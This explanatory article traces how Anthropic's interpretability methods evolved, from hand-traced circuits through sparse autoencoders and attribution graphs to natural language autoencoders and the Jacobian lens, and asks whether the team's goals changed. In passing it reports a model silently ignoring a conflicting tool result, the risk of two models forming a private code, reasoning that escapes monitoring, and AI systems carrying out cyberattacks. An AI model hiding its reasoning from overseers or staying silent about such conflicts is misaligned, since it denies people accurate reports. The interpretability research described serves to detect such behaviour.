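# Anthropic's interpretability research: what its long-run goals are, and whether they stayed fixed as its methods changed

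## The team, its subject and the difference between a goal and a method

Anthropic, an American AI company founded in 2021 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, develops the Claude family of large language models. Its interpretability team studies how such models turn input text into output text by analysing their internal parts. Researchers call this kind of research on neural networks mechanistic interpretability. Since 2021 the team has changed its main technique several times, while its stated reasons for doing the work have changed much less. It is harder to tell whether the aims themselves stayed fixed or only the wording did, and the answer depends on what exactly the team is trying to understand.

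### Why a trained network is opaque

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that behaviour into it, but nobody writes a language model's behaviour. Engineers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Amodei repeats Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, makes the same point with a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

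Olah prefers to compare neural networks to software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run but a person can barely read. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) told an audience of researchers that a neural network has the binary (its parameters) but never had source code. The goal is to recover something like source code. He guessed that this would be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a very large operating system, but still possible, though he admitted to knowing little about reverse engineering ordinary software.

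### Activations, features and circuits

While a model processes a text, each of its layers produces an activation, which is a long list of numbers. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept, and in models that recognise images some do. Olah's standard example is a neuron that detects cars. It receives positive weights from a neuron that detects windows, at the top of its field of view, and from one that detects wheels, at the bottom. A single weight is just a number, but a researcher who knows which neurons these weights connect can read them as an instruction to look for wheels under windows.

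The detectors for windows, wheels and cars are features, and they form a circuit together with the weights that connect them. More generally, a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across the neurons' activations, so a feature may involve one neuron or thousands.

That definition leaves open what counts as "one concept". In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three answers and used the last, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this was slightly circular. A few months later Olah said he had no compelling definition. He did not want to define features as concepts that humans understand, because a model might have others, and he was looking for the basic unit of the network's computation.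 He thought a field could do good work while its definitions were still improving. That is reasonable for research, but the lack of a settled definition is more of a problem for a goal such as listing every feature, because nobody can tell whether the list is complete without knowing what counts as a feature.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A network can store more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and a very small case is enough to show how it works. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to keep track of three concepts. It can give them three directions at equal angles, like the corners of a triangle:

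| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Screwdrivers | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Friendship | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the network multiplies the current activation by that concept's row, number by number, and adds up the results. If the text is about Paris, the three checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A common operation called a ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the right answer of 1, 0 and 0. If Paris and screwdrivers occur together, their rows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right concepts but at half strength. If all three concepts occur together, their rows add up to zero and the network detects none of them. So the scheme works well as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning that they rarely occur together.

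Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements, at least in tiny networks. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with errors on important features counting more heavily. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the table. Networks without the ReLU never gained by storing more features than dimensions, because nothing removed the interference between them.

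Large networks have much more room for this. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues nonetheless wrote that it was very unclear how far their findings carried over to real networks.

Neither neuron in the table belongs to a single concept. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, a property that is easy to confuse with superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemanticity, which a researcher can see by studying one neuron, from superposition, which a researcher can demonstrate only by finding more features than there are neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only suggestive evidence of superposition.

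On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire and a former collaborator of Olah's, argued that the field had misread this evidence. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which both have. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported his preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, as about 90% of "neuron poles".

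Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that Cammarata's idea of a single meaning was too loose and doubted that the approach could guarantee a complete picture. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more enthusiastic, but warned in *I Can See Everything* that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. The essay weakens the inference from puzzling neurons to superposition. It does not affect the evidence from toy networks, because the experimenters chose the features in those networks and could count them.

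### From Google to Anthropic

Olah began this line of work at Google and continued it at OpenAI, where he led the interpretability team. Up to 2020 the field mostly studied image models. That year the OpenAI team published *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. According to *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, *Zoom In* proposed that features, understood as directions, are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that weights connect them into circuits. The paper was part of the Circuits thread, a series of articles that the online journal Distill published from March 2020 to April 2021.

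When Amodei, Olah and others left to start Anthropic, they made mechanistic interpretability a central part of the company and applied it to language models. Distill had stopped publishing, so the team set up its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, named after the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The team began there by asking whether researchers could reverse engineer these models "into human-understandable computer programs". By Amodei's account, the first results came quickly, including simple mechanisms for copying and for continuing a sequence. Then the team found that the vast majority of neurons responded to many unrelated words and concepts, and progress stalled for a while.

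### End goals, intermediate targets and methods

The team's reaction to that obstacle shows why it helps to distinguish between an end goal (the research's final purpose), an intermediate target (a checkable result on the way there) and a method (the technique in use at a given time).

Olah (2023) drew much the same distinction in *Interpretability Dreams*. He described the team's work at the time as an attempt to resolve superposition, and discussed "The End Goals" in a separate section. One end goal was to be able to make safety claims like "a model will never lie", and he called the research direction that might support such claims a "north star" with a significant chance of not working. Resolving superposition was an intermediate target. Elhage and colleagues had already defined a solution to it as any method that let researchers enumerate all of a model's features, without specifying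 a technique. "Any solution is on the table", they wrote. Researchers could train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two approaches.

The team came to rely on the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is one way of finding the directions afterwards, and Anthropic calls dictionary learning "a method" in an information sheet for lay readers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced another method, the natural language autoencoder, which puts activations into words.

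The levels can fail separately. If sparse autoencoders work badly, there may still be another way to resolve superposition. If Cammarata is right, resolving superposition was largely the wrong target, but wanting to know that a model will never lie is as reasonable as before.

What counts as a goal also differs between the interpretability team and the company. The team's goal is to understand models, which the company treats as one of several routes to safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet", says the company has "little attachment" to its current research plans, and promises a change of direction if other work looks more promising. That promise applies to interpretability as a whole, so replacing one interpretability technique with another does not test it.

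### How a goal can change under the same name

The team's current page on Anthropic's website presents its goal as stable and its methods as changing. The team wants to explain why large language models behave as they do, which should help it find problems that are hard to see from the outside, such as when a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Under the heading "An evolving approach", the team writes that its early work mapped internal mechanisms, and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models and describes their workings in plain language.

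The aim has changed slightly, though. In an earlier version of the page, preserved by the reference site Longterm Wiki, it was to explain behaviour in detail and then use the explanations to solve problems ranging from bias to misuse. The current version no longer mentions detail, and it refers to identifying problems rather than solving them. Edits to a web page are weak evidence, and whoever made them may have meant nothing by them. But "explain the model's behaviour" can mean either giving a complete account of a network or making a useful remark about one answer, so a team could move from the first to the second without announcing a new goal.

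A goal has stayed fixed only if its object, its standard of success and the reason for wanting it have all stayed the same. The object is what the researchers want to understand or detect, which may be a whole model, one kind of behaviour, or a single response. The reason matters because it determines which shortfalls are tolerable. A partial account can satisfy curiosity but may not be enough for someone who has to approve a model for release. Olah wanted safety, and admitted that curiosity and a sense of beauty also motivated him. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the team wanted to understand models better and "assess their fitness for purpose".

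Differences in the standard of success are the easiest to miss. In *Core views*, the company hoped for something like a "code review" that would either identify unsafe aspects of a model or provide strong guarantees of its safety. A tool that finds nine out of ten flaws does very well at identifying unsafe aspects but can't provide strong guarantees, since the tenth flaw may be the one that matters. Comparing standards of success can also show that a goal has stayed the same despite new wording. Amodei's "MRI for AI", for example, might turn out to be the same goal as the "code review".

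Four of the team's aims have lasted long enough, or mattered enough, to test in this way. The oldest is a full mechanistic account, a description of a model's internals complete enough that any claim about its behaviour could be checked against it. The second, enumerative safety, means listing all of a model's features to make claims about everything it could do. The third covers the microscope and the biology of a model, which are framings more than goals but involve assumptions about what kind of understanding is possible. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of the team, said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that its mandate is basically to understand how the models work, and compared this to finding out how a mouse works by switching parts off and seeing what stops. The fourth is reliable detection, the only aim with a deadline. In April 2025 Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that by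 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

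## How the methods changed and the reasons given

### Circuits traced by hand

The team began with models small enough to analyze by hand. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, when a large model such as GPT-3 had 96. These small transformers had only attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. They lacked a normal transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately and contain the neurons that had puzzled researchers. Elhage and colleagues explained that modern language models were so large and complex that it was most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models and work up.

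Their mathematics relies on the way a transformer's layers connect. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Every layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Because the layers' outputs are added together, a researcher can multiply out a small attention-only model into separate paths from input to output and inspect the weights along each one. In a one-layer model, the paths amount to rules about three tokens. For example, "mind" is more likely to come next if the current token is "in" and "keep" came earlier.

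An attention layer is made up of units called attention heads, and in a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Suppose a text mentions "Amelia Okafor" and later "Amelia" again, and each name is one token. A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Okafor" now includes a record of "Amelia". At the second "Amelia", a head in the second layer attends to the position of "Okafor" because of that record, and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues called this second-layer head an induction head. It needs the record from an earlier layer, so they found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

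In March 2022 the team followed this up with a paper on the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the paper also reported a previously unknown phase change, or abrupt shift, in language models during training.

This early work is arguably still the closest the team has come to reading a network like a program, because the rules come straight from the weights and apply to any input. But it covered only toy models and did not cover MLP layers. In a standard transformer, those layers hold roughly two thirds of the weights outside the vocabulary tables, so the team soon had to address them.

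### A change to the network itself

The team had made little progress on MLP layers, as *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. In June 2022 it tried to train models whose neurons would be easier to interpret in the first place. It did this by replacing the activation function, the operation that turns a neuron's input into its output, with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

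SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax converts that list into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. The formula then multiplies each input by its share.

In a layer of four neurons, if one neuron receives 4 and the others 0, its share is about 0.95 and its output is 3.8, so the signal passes almost unchanged. If each neuron instead receives 2, the input vector has the same length, but each share is 0.25 and each output is only 0.5, so the signal shrinks to a quarter of its original length. This activation function therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron, since a feature spread over several neurons comes out weaker.

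After the change, human evaluators who did not know which model a neuron came from found more neurons that seemed to match a concept, and the models performed about as well as before. But the team suspected that the change had made some features clearer by hiding others. *Interpretability Isn't Free*, a critical post about the result, quotes the team's description of SoLU as "a double-edged sword", because it made the features that lined up with neurons much easier to study, while many other features that the model needed probably did not line up with any neuron. This is a problem for safety work, because someone who inspects such a model finds many tidy neurons and may not realise how much of the computation is elsewhere. The method also does not help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

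The idea of changing the architecture looks a little better in hindsight. Cammarata's essay reports that researchers first found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Engineers had developed ordinary architectural improvements to help deep layers learn, not to make them interpretable, yet with these improvements 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This result comes from one image model, but it suggests that some of what the team was trying to fix in 2022 came from the design of the networks.

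### Sparse autoencoders

The team's next approach left the network unchanged and trained a second, much simpler network to interpret it. In October 2023, the team used one such network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The team reasoned that polysemantic neurons made poor units of analysis. One neuron in the one-layer model, for example, was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

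An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates a strength fᵢ for each entry in the dictionary, with negative values set to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts, and so the dictionary itself, to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find. People or other language models label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most.

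The two-neuron network with Paris, screwdrivers and friendship shows why the loss includes a penalty. When a text mentions Paris and screwdrivers, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for the three concepts rebuild it exactly. So do strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both give zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for the correct strengths and 5λ for the wrong ones.

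The same arithmetic can also produce a wrong answer. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction that points at (0.5, 0.87), one entry for "Paris and screwdrivers" rebuilds the activation with a penalty of only λ. The loss is lower for shorter descriptions, but the shortest description does not always use the network's own concepts.

In 2024 the team applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Tracing circuits by hand had never made it possible to study such a model, and for a while SAEs seemed to be the solution. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay account from September 2026, describes the disappointment that followed. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague, so that a feature for "God" might also respond to awe-inspiring text in general,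 or to text with no logical connection to religion. And when researchers tried to use features for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well. The account simplifies the history of a whole field, but Anthropic's own researchers had similar complaints. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that SAEs have unpredictable gaps in coverage and that their features can be hard to interpret.

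If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers who relied on SAEs were studying an approximation when they could have studied the network itself. After the essay, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published evidence from language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They found that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. That would make SAEs unnecessary for many purposes, though it does not make the features they found useless.

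### From features to attribution graphs

Even a perfect dictionary would only list which features are active at one point in the network. It would not show how the network got from input to output, as the hand-traced circuits had. Putting one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it does not solve this, because the neurons in between respond nonlinearly, which makes the effect of one feature on another depend on the rest of the activation.

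The team's solution, published as *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025, uses a different kind of dictionary called a transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activation it takes in, while a transcoder usually takes in the activation before an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the activation after it (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). It can therefore replace the layer, doing roughly the same job with features instead of neurons. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one feature instead of ten near-copies.

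The team makes an attribution graph as follows:

1. It trains a CLT on the model's activations over a large body of text.
2. It runs the original model on one prompt and records where each attention head attended.
3. It substitutes the CLT for the MLP layers and keeps the recorded attention fixed. Wherever the CLT's output differs from the real one, it adds an error term to make up the difference, so that the substitute gives exactly the original answer.
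4. It calculates how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the answer. With attention fixed and the neurons gone, these effects are linear, so each contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by a connecting weight.
5. It removes features and connections that had little influence on the answer, and groups similar features together.
6. It suppresses or strengthens some of the features in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

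In a 2026 example, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models, an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' attribution graph of this response, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was processing the question. At the answer, they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result. So the model had computed the answer in advance and used that answer.

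In moving to attribution graphs, the team gave up the generality of its first method, since each graph describes only one prompt. The reason is partly technical. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a fixed "virtual weight" can be calculated between any two features, which would describe the network for all inputs. But all features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so many pairs have large weights between them by accident. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team found that many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A graph of a single prompt leaves out many of these accidental weights because it includes only the features active on that prompt.

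Because attention is held fixed, the graph can include information that a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. When nuppal tried to replace all of GPT-2, this required separate transcoders for the MLP layers, the choice of where to attend, and the information that attention moves. The error terms are unexplained parts of the computation, so a graph with large error terms leaves much of the answer unexplained.

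A graph also depends on the labels given to its features, and those labels can mislead. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal research notes, describes two CLT features that both seemed to mean "green". Both were active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about the codes that web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

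To see how common the problem was, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored the position of the right one from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last). Random guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts that activated each feature most, which researchers normally use to label features, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the list of later features that each candidate connected to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output words that each feature promoted improved it to 0.355. The test covered only these ten groups, which were deliberately hard cases.

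### Natural language autoencoders

With all these methods, someone still has to interpret a list of features or a graph. Some researchers had already trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English, but they could train them only on cases where they knew what an activation contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted plain-English output without having to know the questions or the answers beforehand.

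A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation goes into the prompt in place of one token, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, is a copy that ends at the layer from which the activation came. It gets only the paragraphs, and it has to produce the original list of numbers. If h is the activation, training minimises the average over many texts of

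reconstruction loss = ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with a text as input and a known activation as the target. The verbalizer is harder to train because it outputs separate words, and the usual method of passing small corrections backwards through a network does not work across them. The team therefore uses reinforcement learning. In the version for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards, and training makes them more likely. An additional penalty discourages large changes from how the verbalizer wrote at the start.

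The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, and first trained both models on the resulting summaries. The researchers admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer first learns to write what another model would guess from reading the text, then learns from the activations which guesses improve the reconstruction.

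The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if they are perfect. After training on the summaries it was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the reconstructions miss 30% of the variation between activations. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the descriptions don't rely on a private code. The score is less useful for comparing NLAs. The one for Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were.

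The descriptions also contain confabulations, or plainly false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. The error rate was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. However, they could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. These patterns may not hold for claims about what the model is computing, which are the main reason to use an NLA.

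Researchers can partly check an NLA's descriptions by editing them and seeing whether the model's behavior changes to match. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Even so, this result would be hard to explain if the description had nothing to do with the activation.

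By using NLAs, the team gave up a mechanism that researchers can inspect. An SAE performs a simple calculation, whereas the verbalizer is itself a large language model. Nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given phrase, and the verbalizer may infer things that the activation does not contain. The descriptions also don't show what algorithm the model used. NLAs also take a lot of compute because they write about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

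Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as a participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar design in 2023. The idea did not obviously come out of the SAE programme. Its main use so far has been auditing models before release, where an investigator often has no precise question to ask.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 the team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, another way to translate activations into words, which does not need a second language model. For each token (roughly, a word) in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens measures how much an activation would tend to make the model produce that token, now or later in the text.

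A small change to the activation at one layer and position passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activation at that position and later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records how much each number in the final activation changes for a small change in each number of the original. The team calculates this matrix for many positions in a thousand prompts and takes the average, J. To interpret an activation h, the team multiplies h by J, applies the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every word, and takes the highest-scoring words as the interpretation.

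Averaging the Jacobian over a thousand varied prompts separates words that the model is ready to use from words that it happens to be about to use. A representation of "spider" might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a story about a barn. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix these local effects with the representation's general tendency to make the model talk about spiders if an occasion arises. In the average, the local effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the general tendency.

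Older methods skipped this step or did it differently. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to an earlier activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates, and its results for early layers are often unintelligible. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps, which are often the most interesting part.

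In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The team built the lens from effects on output words and concedes that some such relationship was to be expected, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a more telling case, a question about how many legs an animal has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The model never had to say either animal's name, so the representation must have played a part in working out the answer.

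The team also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. It split the representation into the part that a small set of J-lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The J-lens part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but when the team used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Using the remainder, scaled to the same strength, had this effect in 5% of trials. This is strong evidence that the lens picks out something the model relies on when it reports a concept, and that most of a concept's representation serves some other purpose.

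It also means that the lens ignores most of what is in an activation. The part it can capture was never more than 10% of the variance at any layer. In roughly the first third of the model the readings are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they only predict the next token. The basic version has entries only for single tokens, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Another weakness is that some positions in a text give very noisy Jacobians, which the original average counted as much as any other. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version, the J++ lens, that addresses this last weakness. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones.

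### What stayed in use

The team has kept most of its earlier methods while adding new ones. In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a month after the NLA paper, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Once researchers have found an important feature, they can monitor other transcripts for it or use it in an attribution graph. Finding it is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

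To fix this, they averaged the activations over a whole message and trained an SAE on the averages, using a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 and wrongly answered 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE produced a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. The averaged features lost some detail. A judge model that had to pick out a message from ten candidates succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. But when the task was to describe the message completely, it preferred the averaged features in 77% of cases.

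Researchers also use one method to check another. With the rigged code tool, NLA descriptions led them to suspect that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and they then used the attribution graph to test this. This order suits the two methods because an NLA produces explanations quickly but can include false details, while a graph takes more work and stays closer to the actual computation.

Even the original project of reading weights continues on a small scale. In July 2025, Olah revisited the 2021 framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), using the language of features. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues returned to a one-layer transformer. They broke the model down into virtual weights and scored each by how strongly it affects the output and whether the effect helps. They hope researchers could remove the accidental connections and be left with a sparse network that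 they can read. They still describe reading a network like a computer program as an "ambitious hope" for the field.

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey added that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

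Lindsey gave several reasons. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems had also behaved badly in ways that needed investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

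Up to 2025 the team mostly changed methods because of technical obstacles. It could not interpret MLP layers, then found that neurons mixed concepts, and then that lists of features did not explain computations. In 2026 the company's practical needs also became a reason. Lindsey wrote the post after the NLA and J-lens papers appeared, so it may make the change look more planned than it was. But the NLA paper had already presented auditing as the method's main application.

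| Method | Stated reason | What the team gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-traced circuits (2021–2022) | Start with the simplest models and work up | Large models and MLP layers |
| Softmax linear units (2022) | Make MLP neurons match concepts | A clear view of features that do not line up with neurons; use on existing models |
| Sparse autoencoders (2023–2024) | Find more consistent units than neurons | Exact reconstruction; an account of how features interact |
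| Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs (2025) | Trace the steps from a prompt to an answer | Descriptions that hold for every prompt; the reasons for attention patterns |
| Natural language autoencoders (2026) | Get readable descriptions without knowing what to look for | Insight into mechanisms; factual reliability; low cost |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | Find what a model is ready to put into words | Most of the activation; many concepts longer than one token |

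## A full mechanistic account as a goal

Olah and others were working towards something like a full mechanistic account before Anthropic existed. In 2025 the team still called its goal reverse engineering, but it had changed its expectations of what the work would produce.

### How the team has worded the aim

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They wanted to take single neurons and even single weights seriously, and asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. For InceptionV1, the image model they were studying, which has about 10,000 neurons, this was a lot of work but not an absurd amount. In the introduction to the Circuits thread in Distill, the organisers invited other researchers to help go through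 the model "neuron by neuron".

The best example of what Olah and colleagues hoped to achieve is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. The researchers could see in the weights how the network builds these neurons. At every point along the curve, the detector receives positive weights from simpler detectors for curves at a similar angle, and negative weights from those at opposing angles. The researchers then set all the weights by hand according to this description, and the result behaved much like the original neurons. This is a demanding test of understanding, and few later results in the field have had evidence as convincing. The researchers still did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they could not rule out that something else occasionally activated the detectors.

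In 2021 the Transformer Circuits Thread applied the aim to language models and described the desired result as a computer program that humans could understand. By 2023 Olah was describing a full mechanistic account as a foundation that researchers could use to check claims but would not normally work with directly. In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he listed the hurdles that remained before researchers could understand neural networks mechanistically, followed by a final challenge, to "actually understand the neural network". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the team's goal was "to reverse engineer how these models work on the inside".

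The phrase "reverse engineer" stayed in use while the work it described changed. The object of study grew from one image model to language models in general, but what the team explained narrowed to a model's response to one prompt. The standard of success loosened from rebuilding a part by hand to partially tracing the steps behind an answer. The reason for the work also shifted towards safety from natural science, which is how *Zoom In* presented it. The team did not treat partial traces as the goal. It called its 2025 method a stepping stone and thought it would quite likely publish significantly different methods later. The aim was about as broad in 2025 as in 2021, but the team's results were further from it than the shared wording suggests.

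### Why start with the smallest parts

Studying single neurons seems a roundabout way to find out whether a model lies, and Olah conceded that starting there was in many ways "a very strange decision". He argued that researchers who start from the question they care about easily draw wrong conclusions about neural networks. A researcher who looks for evidence of a plausible hypothesis will usually find some, even if the hypothesis is wrong, because much of the network's computation correlates with it.

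His example is a detector for dog heads, which image models do have. The usual tool for finding one is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the image shows a dog's head from a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer's activation. A researcher might apply the probe one layer too early, where the network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but not yet for whole heads. The probe would give the snout, fur and eye detectors positive weights and predict dog heads very accurately. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector, when the probe combined the parts.

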